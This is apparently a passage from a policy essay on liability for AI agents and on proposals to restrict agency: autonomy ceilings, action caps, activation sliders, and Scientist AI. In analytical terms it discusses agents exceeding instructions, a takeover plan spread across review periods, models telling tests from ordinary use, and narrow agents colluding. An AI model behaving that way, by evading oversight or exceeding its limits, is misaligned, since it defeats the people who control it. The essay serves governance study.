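Suppose firm A trains a language model, and firm B turns it into a purchasing agent. Firm C, a chain of bakeries that uses about 1,000 tonnes of flour a year, tells the agent to buy next year's flour at no more than £400 a tonne. Mills are charging £430 a tonne for an order of that size, but one mill offers £400 on orders of 6,000 tonnes. The agent orders 6,000 tonnes, and the contract does not let C cancel. C resells the 5,000 tonnes it cannot use at £200 a tonne and loses £1 million.

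None of the firms did anything outrageous. A had seen in tests that its model sometimes met a numerical target by changing something the user hadn't mentioned, but kept the results confidential. B programmed the agent to ask for approval if a price went over the customer's limit, but nobody there thought about quantities. C's manager assumed that a purchasing agent would work out how much flour the bakeries needed.

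Reed and colleagues distinguish goal autonomy, which C kept, from solution autonomy (the freedom to choose the means), which C gave to the agent. They consider treating the agent like an employee, whose mistakes C would be liable for anyway. But they think an agent is harder to predict than an employee, because it can confuse correlation with cause and its tolerance for risk may differ from its user's in ways that are hard to detect. A human buyer might have ordered too much flour, but probably not six years' supply, because flour spoils.

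### Whether anyone could have foreseen the order

In English law, people must take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable injury to those their actions closely affect. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that this rule is hard to apply to an agent's user, because the agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt. The user can foresee the steps the task obviously requires. For example, C's manager knew the agent would sign a contract with a mill, but had no reason to expect this particular contract.

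According to *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), courts could usually assign liability for older software by relying on either the user's control or the manufacturer's foresight. If somebody uses a chatbot to draft a contract and the draft contains errors, a court will probably hold the user liable. With a fully autonomous machine, liability depends on what its maker should have expected. Agents weaken both grounds at once, because an agent can take actions its user did not choose, and its maker may never have heard of that user.

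The obvious reply is that the law normally requires only the kind of harm to be foreseeable, not the exact accident. B could not have predicted the flour order, but a firm that sells purchasing agents can predict that one of them will some day buy too much of something. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) applies this reasoning to agents in general. It argues that after so many published incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions and took irreversible actions, deployers know or ought to know about this kind of harm.

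If that is right, each publicised failure weakens the first premise. But the reply does not help the first victims of a new kind of failure, and people use agents partly because agents find solutions nobody had thought of.

Ordinary people seem to think about foresight in similarly broad terms. In the experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged who had caused a harm, such as a hacking incident, and who could have foreseen it. Their ratings of foresight mostly matched their ratings of cause and blame, and did not depend on how close each party was to the harm. The paper suggests that participants rating the developer may have been asking whether it should have expected some harm, rather than this particular hack. A jury that reasoned this way would be fairly hard on firm A. That might be unfair, since almost any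 developer can expect some harm from a product that millions of people use.

### Whether anyone could have stopped it

The second premise is weaker than the first, because a firm can limit actions that it cannot predict. B did not need to foresee the flour contract to block any order more than 20% larger than the customer's last one. Reed and colleagues largely accept this. They write that policies for reviewing an agent's decisions cannot be enough, and that a firm must also use technical limits to prevent the agent from making decisions beyond what the firm expects.

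Some of those means can sit outside the agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares agents to drivers. Training drivers helps prevent accidents, but so do traffic lights and speed cameras, which also work on badly trained drivers. The equivalent for C's agent would be an oversight layer, software that flags unusual actions and lets a person reject them. Another tool is a rollback, which undoes an action afterwards. C could install an oversight layer on its own, but rolling back the flour contract would need the mill's agreement, and the mill may refuse because the contract is its biggest sale of the year.

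Agent identifiers deal with a different problem, an agent that goes wrong in many places at once. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) describes a hypothetical recommendation agent that malfunctions and floods discussion forums and overloads websites without its user noticing. Any one website can block the agent, but it can then move on to another. If it has to show an identifier at each one, websites can warn one another about it. This only works if most services ask for identifiers and recognise them, whereas a firm can benefit from an oversight layer even if no other firm has one.

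Chan and colleagues acknowledge the tools' weaknesses. Thieves can steal identifiers, and a leaked log of an agent's activity would show criminals which users are worth attacking. A certificate saying that an agent is safe could be worse than no certificate. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often did no checking, and one study found that the sites it had certified were less trustworthy than those it hadn't. There is also very little evidence about how well any of these tools work on agents. Raji and Bashir reviewed 21 peer-reviewed papers on governing agents and labeled only one as empirical in their table.

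In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) is more doubtful about control, starting from the law and economics of people who act on behalf of others, such as company directors and estate agents. The person they act for, called the principal, usually keeps them in line by rewarding them, watching them, and dismissing or suing them if they misbehave. Rewards don't work as well on AI agents, because they don't necessarily care about money, and a developer who made them care would create the conflict of interest that the law tries to prevent. Rewards would also address the wrong problem, since AI agents often do harm through incompetence rather than disloyalty. C's agent, for example, was perfectly loyal in meeting the price it was given.

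Monitoring agents is expensive when they work faster than people can follow, and a firm that checks every step loses much of the benefit of using them. A second AI system could monitor the first, but it may have its own faults. Punishment fails for the same reason as reward, because an agent has no savings to lose and no fear of prison.

Although all this shows that the law cannot discipline an agent as it disciplines a person, the law may still be able to discipline firms A, B and C, which do care about money. Kolt therefore proposes liability, more visibility into what agents do, and aligning agents with more than their users' interests. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) criticises this approach for relying on alignment and visibility instead of the design of institutions. Kolt also co-wrote Cohen's 2024 proposal to forbid the most capable long-term planning agents. The two positions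 are compatible because a firm can pay damages for a bad contract but cannot compensate for a lasting loss of control.

### Knowledge in one firm, control in another

The third premise is the strongest part of the case. Reed and colleagues argue that it is fair to hold a firm responsible for a harm only if the firm had both the knowledge and the power to prevent it. The developer knows how its model tends to fail but not what customers will use it for. A second firm customises the model for the setting where harm happens, but such firms are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer. The business that uses the customised model knows its own work best but understands the software least of the three.

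C also could not have found out by asking. Suppliers keep test results confidential, and some risks are unknown even to the firm that created them. Other risks arise only in combination. In the flour example, A's secret test result, B's approval rule and C's vague instruction were each harmless separately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says it is uncertain whether existing liability law is adequate, partly because outsiders can rarely trace a harm to a particular design choice.

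Chan and colleagues would link each agent, or its actions, to a legal person, much as a number plate links a car to its keeper. The name would stay private, and an intermediary could hold it until a victim had good reason to ask for it. This could be enough to establish who is responsible when an anonymous agent runs a scam. It adds little in the flour case, because everybody already knows that the agent was buying for C. Activity logs would help more there. They would show that B's software checked the price, found it acceptable and never looked at the quantity, although they would not show what A knew.

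Legal claims over AI software have begun to reach the companies that deploy and supply it. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), which *Law at the Speed of AI* cites, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In *Mobley v Workday*, also in 2024, a federal court in California allowed a claim that a supplier of software for screening job applicants had acted as the employer's agent. The court did not decide whether the supplier was liable, but its ruling means that a supplier in B's position cannot count on its customer taking all the blame.

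Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose dividing blame according to how each firm designed its part. Suppose a developer designs an agent that creates helper agents and prevents the user from seeing what they do. The user's failure to step in then does not excuse the developer, whose design made that failure predictable. If the user is naive, the developer bears most of the responsibility. If the user deliberately misuses the agent, the user's conduct may displace the developer's liability, though the developer may still bear some for building a tool so easy to exploit.

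Under this approach, B would probably be liable if its approval screen showed C's manager only the price. But C would have to prove its case, and A and B hold most of the evidence. A right to see the relevant test results and logs might therefore help C more than a new theory of fault.

British financial regulators have made IT suppliers share information by placing duties on the firms that hire them. A firm that outsources its IT must make sure that the supplier discloses developments that could seriously affect its service, cooperates with the regulator and gives access to data and premises. Suppliers responded by writing special terms for financial customers, but businesses outside finance have no financial regulator to bargain for them. The Treasury can also designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the financial system, which puts the supplier itself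 under supervision. Reed and colleagues expect the large AI developers to become candidates for designation. They also foresee trouble with overlapping rules from dozens of countries and with foreign governments, which may object when British regulators supervise their companies.

### Explanations that cannot be trusted

If C's manager asks the agent why it ordered 6,000 tonnes, it will give a sensible answer, but that answer may have nothing to do with what caused the order. Running the task again may not help, because the agent may order a different amount. B therefore cannot be sure what to repair. A regulator who investigates has a similar problem, since one bad order is poor evidence of whether this agent, or others like it, will do the same again.

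Reed and colleagues worry that firms will respond with risk assessments and review meetings that satisfy an inspector but do nothing to control the agent. Firms also have an incentive to keep their monitoring superficial, because close monitoring produces evidence against them, and without it they can plead ignorance. That evidence can also expose them under other laws. If a bank monitors an agent because the financial regulator requires it and discovers bias, it may have proved that it is breaking data protection law and the EU AI Act as well.

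Engineers can correct a system without knowing why it made a mistake, which partly answers the objection. B could give the agent the same purchasing task 1,000 times with different prices and count the absurd orders, then add a limit on quantity and count again, which nobody could do with a human buyer. Kolt argues more generally that agents are in some ways easier to observe than people, because they can record everything they do and researchers can experiment on them freely. Such tests would still miss very rare mistakes, and mistakes that an agent avoids only because it recognises the test.

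Pleading ignorance does little to help a defendant when the law judges results, as data protection law does, at least on paper. The Dutch tax authority used an automated system that wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. It argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection regulator rejected that argument. In 2023 Italy's data protection regulator temporarily banned ChatGPT because the service was including personal data in its answers without a legal basis, so regulators already use short bans to enforce ordinary rules.

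These duties are less strict in practice than they appear. Regulators publish guidance, treat firms that follow it leniently, and hesitate to impose heavy penalties for isolated failures. Reed and colleagues judge that the real standard is a form of due diligence, stricter than reasonable care but much less strict than an absolute duty.

### What Reed and colleagues conclude

Reed and colleagues do not propose banning agents or any class of them. They conclude that the fundamental methods of regulation, including required outcomes and risk management, are "still appropriate tools" for agents. But they want regulators to extend the rules to the supply chain, set standards for AI decisions, and monitor agents while they work instead of reading reports afterwards. People could not keep up, so AI systems would almost certainly do the monitoring. Somebody might also need the authority to suspend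 an agent.

They think activities involving autonomous AI are unlikely ever to be entirely free of risk, and they expect firms to judge whether the residual risk is justifiable. They set no numerical limit, but suggest as a working standard that an agent should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. They write that firms already accept that an employee might go rogue and will have to accept the same of AI.

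This is the weakest step in an otherwise careful paper, because Reed and colleagues have already argued that agents are less predictable than employees. They also warn that agents built on similar models may all make the same choice at the same time. If 100 bakery chains each had a human buyer with a 1% chance of making a disastrous order in any year, there would be about one disaster a year, and the other 99 chains would be unaffected. If all 100 used B's agent, the average could still be one a year, but there might be 100 disasters in a single year once a century. The agent would have done no worse by the human standard, yet the mills, the banks and B itself would face 100 failures at once. A sensible version of the standard would have to cover failures across all copies of an agent as well as the average performance of one.

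### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, start from a similar worry and do want to rule out fully autonomous agents. All four authors worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into the following year. They sort systems into five levels by how much of a program's behaviour the model determines. The examples in the last column apply these levels to C's flour.

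| Level | What the model determines | Buying flour |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Summarises the mills' price lists |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | Sorts each offer into "accept" or "ask the manager" |
| Tool call | Which tool to use and what to enter | Fills in an order for a purchase the manager has chosen |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next and when to stop | Compares mills, negotiates and orders |
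| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Writes its own trading program and runs it |

They then assess how 14 values, including accuracy, privacy, safety and efficiency, are affected as the level of autonomy rises. They judge that risk increases for nine of them. For example, an inaccurate model that only writes text produces a wrong sentence, but in a multi-step agent one error leads to the next. For the other five, more autonomy can help or harm. A more autonomous agent can save its user more time, but it can also cause problems that take longer to fix. They conclude that risks to people increase with the control a user cedes, and that safety risks are the most worrying because they include loss of life.

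"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" objects only to the highest level of autonomy. It argues that semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control, offer a better balance of benefits and risks, and it does not oppose artificial general intelligence that isn't fully autonomous. It cites a false alarm from 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and bomber crews ran to their stations. People found the mistake by comparing different warning systems.

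The claim that risk rises as people cede control to an agent is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues based it on sorting statements from research, product marketing, surveys and news reports, and did not measure harm. The claim also doesn't always hold. A person who has to approve 500 orders a day will soon approve them without reading, and an agent that needs this approval is then hardly safer than one that doesn't. Mitchell and colleagues also find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, which is harder to accept because in their own analysis the potential for useful help grows with every level of autonomy.

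The biggest problem is the boundary of full autonomy, which their table and text define differently. In the table, an agent is fully autonomous if it creates and runs new code, which programming agents do routinely. In the text, it must do so "beyond predefined constraints", which would exempt a programming agent in a well-sealed environment. The second definition is far more reasonable, but it makes the ban depend on whether the constraints hold, which only risk management can establish. Neither definition covers C's agent, which lost £1 million without writing any code.

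Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe agents along four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (roughly, how much an agent can affect the world), goal complexity, and generality. Autonomy helps determine where an agent needs oversight. They warn that applying the same standard to very different agents creates either needless barriers or dangerous gaps. DeepMind's AlphaGo chose its own moves in the board game Go but could do nothing else. A purchasing agent may be less autonomous, yet it can bankrupt its owner. On this view, a regulator would leave AlphaGo alone and limit the purchasing agent's spending rather than ban it. This approach is more complex than banning one feature, because somebody has to assess every agent on four scales instead of applying one test.

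### Who pays for the flour

As things stand, C probably pays. The United Nations model law on automated contracting makes the user of an automated system responsible for its transactions, unless the other side knew or should have realised that the system was acting in an unintended way. A mill that had sold C 1,000 tonnes a year for a decade should have queried an order for 6,000, but a mill that had never dealt with C might have had no reason to. If an AI agent was selling on the mill's behalf, a court would also have to decide what counts as the mill realising that something was wrong. The model law has force only in countries that adopt it.

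C could then try to recover the money from B, but B's contract may well exclude such losses. Reed and colleagues expect suppliers to resist making promises about agents because their actions are so unpredictable. C has no contract with A, and English courts seldom let one firm sue another in negligence for purely financial loss when they have had no dealings. So C bears the loss, even though it knew the least about the software.

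Strict liability would change this, because whoever the law designates pays for the harm even if they took every reasonable care and could not have foreseen it. That makes the first premise irrelevant, and a firm that has to pay anyway gains much less by not looking. The EU is moving partly in this direction. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. But it compensates only individuals, for harms such as injury and property damage, so a bakery chain could not use it to recover its losses from a bad contract.

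Suppose B were strictly liable to its customers, the 100 bakery chains from the earlier example. Once a century, on average, each chain loses £1 million in the same year, so the expected loss is 1% of £100 million, or £1 million a year. A limit on quantities would prevent this loss and cost B £200,000 a year, so B ought to add one. But if B is worth only £10 million, it can't lose more than that. Its own expected loss is 1% of £10 million, or £100,000 a year, so it saves money by leaving the limit out and risking bankruptcy.

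Compulsory insurance could fix this. An insurer that had to cover the whole £100 million would charge B at least £1 million a year without the limit and far less with it, so B would install the limit. The insurer would have to estimate how often the agent causes large losses and how large they are, but wouldn't have to foresee the flour contract. But a new agent has no record on which to base these estimates, and insurers dislike risks that hit every customer at once. Making A liable as well would add a richer company to pay claims and give A a reason to disclose its test results, but it might also make A reluctant to supply small firms like B.

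Requiring a person to approve every purchase would probably have saved C's £1 million too, if the manager had been paying attention. But someone would also have had to review thousands of acceptable orders, when a limit on quantities would have stopped the bad one. For losses of this size, the gap in the law is a good reason to restrict what agents can do unsupervised and to make their suppliers pay, but a poor reason to ban agents. The case for a ban is stronger when the possible loss is larger than any firm or insurer could cover, because the threat of having to pay for it then has little more effect on A than the threat of a £100 million bill has on B.

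## Ways of restricting agency while keeping useful AI

The bakery chain would have lost almost nothing from a limit on order sizes, but restricting agency itself could mean a much larger loss, because people buy agents to do work without their involvement. The case for restriction therefore also depends on governments being able to limit agency while people keep most of the benefits of AI. Someone who rejects this can still favour a ban, but has to argue that avoiding the danger is worth losing those benefits.

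Proposals restrict agency in three main ways. A ceiling limits how far an agent may act alone, narrowness limits what it knows or may do, and non-agentic AI answers questions without acting. A good test for all three is a hospital that uses an agent to maintain its appointment system. The agent reads error reports, works out what is wrong, then writes and installs a patch (a small change to the software). A good patch ends a fault in minutes, but a bad one can delete a week of appointments.

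### Five versions of one agent

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang treat an agent's autonomy as the developer's choice, separate from its capability. Their five levels would apply to the hospital's agent as follows.

| The engineer's role | Who plans the repair | How the engineer can step in |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The engineer | Does the repair and asks the agent for help with single steps |
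| Collaborator | Both | Edits the plan and takes over any part at any time |
| Consultant | The agent, after asking for advice | Comments, pauses the work and requests changes |
| Approver | The agent | Supplies passwords and accepts or rejects important actions |
| Observer | The agent | Reads the log and can switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues think the operator level suits expert work in which mistakes are expensive, and the approver level suits jobs with many small decisions. They find the observer level hardest to justify, because errors build up over many steps with nobody to correct them. They make exceptions for agents in closed environments, where their actions cannot affect the outside world, and for work so complicated that a person who interfered would make it worse.

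To make the levels enforceable, they propose autonomy certificates, which a government body, a nonprofit or a company could issue. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument that the agent never goes above that level, and the certifier would run its own tests. If the hospital later connected its agent to patient records, the developer would have to renew the certificate.

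The certifier would first run the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If the agent reaches the pass mark, it belongs at the observer level, the highest. If it doesn't, a tester approves or rejects its actions, then gives advice, and so on until the agent passes. An agent that waits for approval can't finish the first round, so it is correctly kept out of the observer level. One that asks for approval but carries on when nobody replies can pass alone, and it is correctly placed there if it does.

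But the test can misjudge an incompetent agent. If the hospital's agent installs patches without asking and half of them fail, it may need a tester's help to reach the pass mark. It could then get a low level even though nothing in its design makes it wait for anyone. A certifier would need to check separately whether the controlling program forces the agent to stop.

The top two levels can also differ little in risk. Feng and colleagues conclude that an agent that earns money by itself is about as risky as one that can do so after a simple approval.

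### A limit on consecutive actions

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, Osogami (2025), who works at IBM Research in Tokyo, proposes limiting how many actions an agent can take in a row before a person has to step in. A regulator could count these actions. Limits on training compute miss the abilities that an agent gains by reasoning for longer when it runs, so Osogami wants a measure that applies however the developer built the agent.

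Osogami assumes that developers can exclude any action that is dangerous by itself, such as launching a nuclear weapon. The remaining danger comes from combinations of actions. A few harmless actions are probably harmless together, but nobody can be sure of that when an agent has chosen thousands or millions of them to serve a goal. Earlier research on safe AI mostly judged an action by the state of the world when the agent took it. That works in a simple simulated world but not on the internet, because nobody can observe its whole state.

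In its simplest form, the rule lets agents take T actions in a row once there is enough evidence that every sequence of up to T − 1 actions carries very low risk. Testing every sequence becomes impractical as T grows. With ten permitted actions, there are 100,000 sequences of five, and a tester could try them all. There are 10²⁰ sequences of 20, which would take about three million years to test at a million per second. Evidence about long sequences therefore has to come from samples, which can easily miss a rare dangerous one.

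A developer would submit a list of permitted actions, the limit, the method for counting actions, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. Osogami leans towards counting only actions with effects outside the agent, such as calls to other software, but leaves the exact choice open. The choice matters because the hospital's agent could write and run a program with 10,000 instructions, and its developer might count this as one action.

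Osogami suggests enforcing the limit through the agent's objective, so that the agent either finishes in time or shuts itself down. Enforcing it in the controlling program seems better, because that program already runs every tool and can keep count without relying on the agent.

Such a cap only partly removes the incentive for a takeover in the warehouse example, where honest work was the better plan over 20 days and a takeover over 1,000. Forcing the agent to stop for review every 20 days would not shorten the period it plans for. An agent trained to collect points over 1,000 days could spread a takeover across several 20-day periods if no reviewer noticed.

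Teams of agents are even harder to limit. About 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged messages during the Hugging Face incident, so a cap of 50 actions per agent would have allowed 60,000 actions in total. Osogami would count the actions of cooperating agents together, but admits to having no solution for agents that cooperate by chance.

### Turning agency down inside the model

Both of those ceilings restrict what happens around the model. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes measuring and changing agency inside it. The paper divides agency into three dimensions, which it treats as separate from intelligence. Preference rigidity is how consistently an agent keeps the same preferences across tasks, such as always rewriting old code where a change of settings would do. Independent operation is how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions without asking anyone.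 Goal persistence is how hard it keeps trying, and how readily it changes its methods, when blocked.

Each layer of a language model passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Researchers can sometimes find a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a concept. They record activations from texts with and without the concept, then fit a weighted sum of the numbers, called a linear probe, that distinguishes the two. Boddy and Joseph build on a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues, who used such probes to read and change a chatbot's internal estimates of its user's age, gender, education and social status.

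For each dimension of agency, one probe would read the current level and another would supply a direction, v, in which to push. The software would then add a multiple of v to the activations h:

h → h + αv.

Setting the multiple, α, to 1 shifts the reading by one standard deviation. If the reading for the hospital's agent is 1.5 standard deviations above the permitted persistence, the software sets α to about −1.5, takes another reading and keeps adjusting α until the reading matches the target. Boddy and Joseph call these controls "agency sliders".

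They would attach four kinds of rule to the readings. Developers would have to test high-risk agents at standard levels of agency before release, much as carmakers run crash tests. Each sector could have its own limits. An agent in critical infrastructure might have low rigidity and little independence but high persistence, because it has to be reliable. Insurers could charge more for agents with higher readings. Finally, governments could ban further development or deployment above a maximum reading, basing the ban on agency instead of capability.

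Boddy and Joseph describe this method but do not test it, and they write that it still needs testing across different fields and types of agent. Tests could check whether the agent's behaviour changes along with the probe's reading. The software stops adjusting the agent when the probe shows the right number, but the agent might still be almost as persistent as before.

They also argue that activations are harder to fake than outputs. A later experiment from LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, complicates this. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues disturbed a model's activations at one sentence, either by masking some of them or by adding random noise, and asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. A model might not notice a slider, because it pushes activations in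 a chosen direction instead of adding random noise. But if the model can detect it, it may be able to tell a test with the slider set to low agency from ordinary use.

Even a slider that worked perfectly would have a drawback. The first attempt at a software repair often fails, and persistence leads the agent to try again. But persistence may also lead it to look for a way around a missing permission. The slider would be most valuable if researchers found that these two kinds of persistence have different directions in the model, so that they could reduce the second and keep the first.

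### Agents with narrow knowledge or few permissions

Bengio and colleagues divide agency differently, into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions available to a system). They argue that a system needs all three to be dangerous in the ways they describe, so removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. A narrow agent has less intelligence, fewer affordances or both.

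To limit an agent's knowledge, a developer can train it on data for a single task, or train a small specialist model on the answers of a large general one (distillation). A self-driving car, for example, decides for itself how to steer but has no knowledge of banks or viruses. Some of the best-known successes of AI, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, needed neither general knowledge nor agency. *Close the Gates* (Aguirre, 2024) adds that if people can specify a task precisely, for example with a score, developers can probably train a machine to do it better than people can.

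Keeping the hospital's agent narrow in this way would be difficult. Repairing unfamiliar software takes broad knowledge of programming, including much of what a hacker needs. Distillation also requires an existing general model. Bengio and colleagues would use one that is not an agent, but a law that capped the capability of all general models would also limit what specialist models could learn from them.

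Limiting permissions is easier and requires no retraining. The hospital can give the agent a copy of the appointment system filled with invented patients, let it test patches there, and have an engineer install the ones that work. If finding the fault takes a day and installing the patch takes a minute, the hospital keeps nearly all the benefit.

This protection fails if the boundary fails, as Anthropic found when a configuration mistake connected its tests to the internet. An agent that knows little outside its task can do less damage when that happens, so it makes sense to limit both knowledge and permissions where possible. Bengio and colleagues warn that narrow agents might collude. An agent that can only move money and an agent that can only write persuasive messages could combine their abilities to do things neither could do alone.

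### How Scientist AI would work

Bengio and colleagues would go further and remove goal-directedness. In their proposed system, Scientist AI, a world model produces theories that explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes this design as a bet that developers can direct growing capability into explanation rather than open-ended action.

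Say the hospital's system has crashed on several Sunday nights. One theory is that the weekly backup causes the crashes. Another is that a clash between the backup, an automatic update and the system clock causes them, and this theory takes 10 more bits to write down. The world model halves a theory's starting weight for every extra bit, so the second theory starts with 1/1,024 of the weight of the first. But the pattern of crashes is 100 times as likely under the second theory as under the first, so its weight rises to 100/1,024 of the first theory's. If there are no other theories, that gives it a probability of about 9%.

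The agent now proposes a patch. If the first theory is right, the patch has a 0.1% chance of deleting appointments, and if the second is right, the chance is 60%. The inference machine averages over both:

0.911 × 0.1% + 0.089 × 60% ≈ 5.4%.

A system that relied only on the more likely theory would have estimated the risk at 0.1%. If the hospital blocks every patch with more than a 1% chance of deleting appointments, it would block this one only if it used the averaged estimate.

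Scientist AI could vet agents' actions in this way, whoever built the agents. Where a safety rule is ambiguous, it would consider the plausible readings and estimate the chance that an action breaks at least one of them. *AI Safety* (2026) treats such a predictor as one of several partly independent safeguards. Bengio and colleagues add that the predictor must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. A guardrail for frontier agents would therefore have to be a frontier model, and a ban on training such models would also block the guardrail unless the law exempted it.

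Two features of the training are meant to keep the predictor from acquiring goals. First, the training data for Scientist AI would record most statements as events, for instance that a company said on a certain date that its product was safe. The predictor would then use all the evidence to answer the separate question of whether the product really is safe. An ordinary language model, by contrast, learns to continue human text, and so learns what people would say.

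Second, training would never reward a prediction based on what happened after someone used it. If developers rewarded a forecaster for long-term accuracy in the real world, it could score well by making the world easier to predict. A forecast of a bank run can cause the bank run. Scientist AI would learn from a fixed set of data, so influencing events would not improve its score. It would also keep no memory between questions, which would make it harder for it to pursue a plan over time.

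### What LawZero has shown by late 2026

LawZero's main result so far is a theoretical argument. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, consider all the predictors that training could produce. They call one dangerous if using it, even behind a guardrail, would raise the chance of a specified serious harm above a set limit. They prove that

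probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of error, before training makes some predictors more likely than others. C is the most by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most 1 in 10,000.

Those numbers are invented, and the proof does not supply real ones or show that R and C are small. The paper argues that R should be small because a serious harm would require many false reassurances that fit together, which random errors rarely produce. It argues that C should be small because training never takes account of what a prediction causes, so it does not directly favour the dangerous predictors. That is plausible, but training could still favour them by accident, and only measurements on real systems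 could show by how much.

The argument also does not cover mistakes a predictor makes because it has too little data, people who misuse a predictor, agents that people build around one, or several predictors working together. The whole argument depends on turning raw text into records of who claimed what. Bengio and colleagues specify what that conversion must achieve but do not provide a finished method.

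LawZero concludes that accuracy and safety reinforce each other. If the assumptions hold, this is true of the predictor, but the hospital might still lose something by using a predictor instead of an agent.

LawZero has not yet demonstrated a working product. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, from November 2026, reports that it plans to demonstrate one in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' models. A lack of money is unlikely to be the obstacle. LawZero began with $40 million from philanthropists and has since announced up to $300 million from Canada and Germany, a figure that The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) gives in Canadian dollars. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the core components at scale.

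The first product may not have the properties the theory describes. The 2025 plan was to retrain an existing frontier model as an early guardrail, and to train a full Scientist AI from scratch later. An existing model has already learned to imitate people, one of the things the design is supposed to avoid. Such a guardrail could still be useful, but the hospital would have to judge it by its record, like any other safeguard.

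### Putting a predictor in a loop

A predictor is no longer harmless if somebody builds the usual agent loop around it, in which software acts on its answers. A short program could query the predictor for the patch most likely to stop the crashes, install it, report the result and repeat. The whole system would be an agent, even though the predictor would still only be answering questions. In a list of human abilities that AI had not matched in 2024, Aguirre put a 90% chance on developers matching human agency by combining existing models with other known techniques, such as wrapping a language model in software.

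Bengio and colleagues accept that a user could do this, on purpose or by accident. They propose putting any agency the system needs into code that people can read, and having the predictor check each action. That would be an improvement on an agent trained with rewards, because the loop's goal is written in the code, while the trained agent's real goal may be one that nobody wrote down.

But a goal that people can read may still be a bad one. In the warehouse example, the takeover really did score highest, so a loop that always chose the plan with the highest predicted score would have found it. Bengio and colleagues recognise that asking for plans can bring such dangers back, and rely on the guardrail to reject harmful plans. This protects people who keep the guardrail on, but someone who stole the model could run it without one. The developer would therefore need strong security, and a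 law against dangerous agents would have to cover what people build from predictors as well as what developers train.

### Why firms may choose agents anyway

In a 2016 essay, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents outperform tools, so users and firms will want agents even if tools are safer. Speed is part of the reason. Suppose a repair takes a hospital's agent 100 steps of one minute each. If an engineer must spend five minutes approving each step, the repair takes 600 minutes, while a competitor that skips the approvals finishes in 100.

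That comparison assumes the strictest possible ceiling. If the engineer approves the work after every 20 steps, there are only five approvals and the repair takes 125 minutes. This keeps most of the speed, provided that the engineer answers promptly and can judge 20 steps in five minutes. At three in the morning, one unanswered request could delay the repair more than all the others together.

Agents may also learn faster, because they can choose their own next experiment. Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor can help choose experiments too. It would sample theories according to their probabilities, simulate what each experiment would show if a theory were true, and suggest the experiments that would best distinguish the theories. People would then decide whether to carry them out. For example, the two theories of the Sunday crashes imply different results if the update moved to Monday,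 so the predictor might suggest moving it.

How well this works depends on how long the experiments take. A drug trial lasts for years, so having people approve the design adds almost no delay. A software test can take a second, so an agent that runs 10,000 of them overnight has a large advantage over a predictor whose suggestions wait until morning for approval. A closed test environment would recover much of that advantage, but it would mean allowing an agent to run there.

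Bengio and colleagues largely agree with Branwen about competition, which they think is already selecting for more agentic AI. They conclude that only global coordination can stop this, and hope that countries will agree more easily if Scientist AI can provide many of the benefits more safely. On this view, a restriction would still be needed even with Scientist AI.

### Whether prediction needs goals of its own

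A deeper objection is that a very good predictor must contain something like an agent. To predict a chess champion's next move, a system has to look for good moves. To judge whether a conjecture is true, it may have to look for a proof, which means deciding what to try first and when to give up. Training that produces a powerful searcher might produce one that searches for ways to affect the world.

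The design does include search. In the 2026 version, one component proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the predictor estimates how likely each is to be true. LawZero describes this as a generator checked by a neutral estimator. The reply to the objection is that searching for an explanation differs from searching for a way to change something. A search for a proof succeeds when the proof is correct, whatever happens afterwards, but a search for a way to keep a server running could succeed by preventing anyone from switching it off.

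That distinction is sound, but it describes what the designers intend the search to do, and training might produce something else. Bengio and colleagues argue that a hidden agenda would make a theory longer and therefore less likely. Ten extra bits of hidden instructions would divide the theory's weight by 1,024. But a system that predicts people well must already contain detailed descriptions of planners and their goals, so a hidden agenda that reused them might need few extra bits. Bengio and colleagues call for more research on this threat and concede that the system could also hold beliefs it cannot express in words, which its written explanations would not reveal.

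### Aguirre's claim about the benefits

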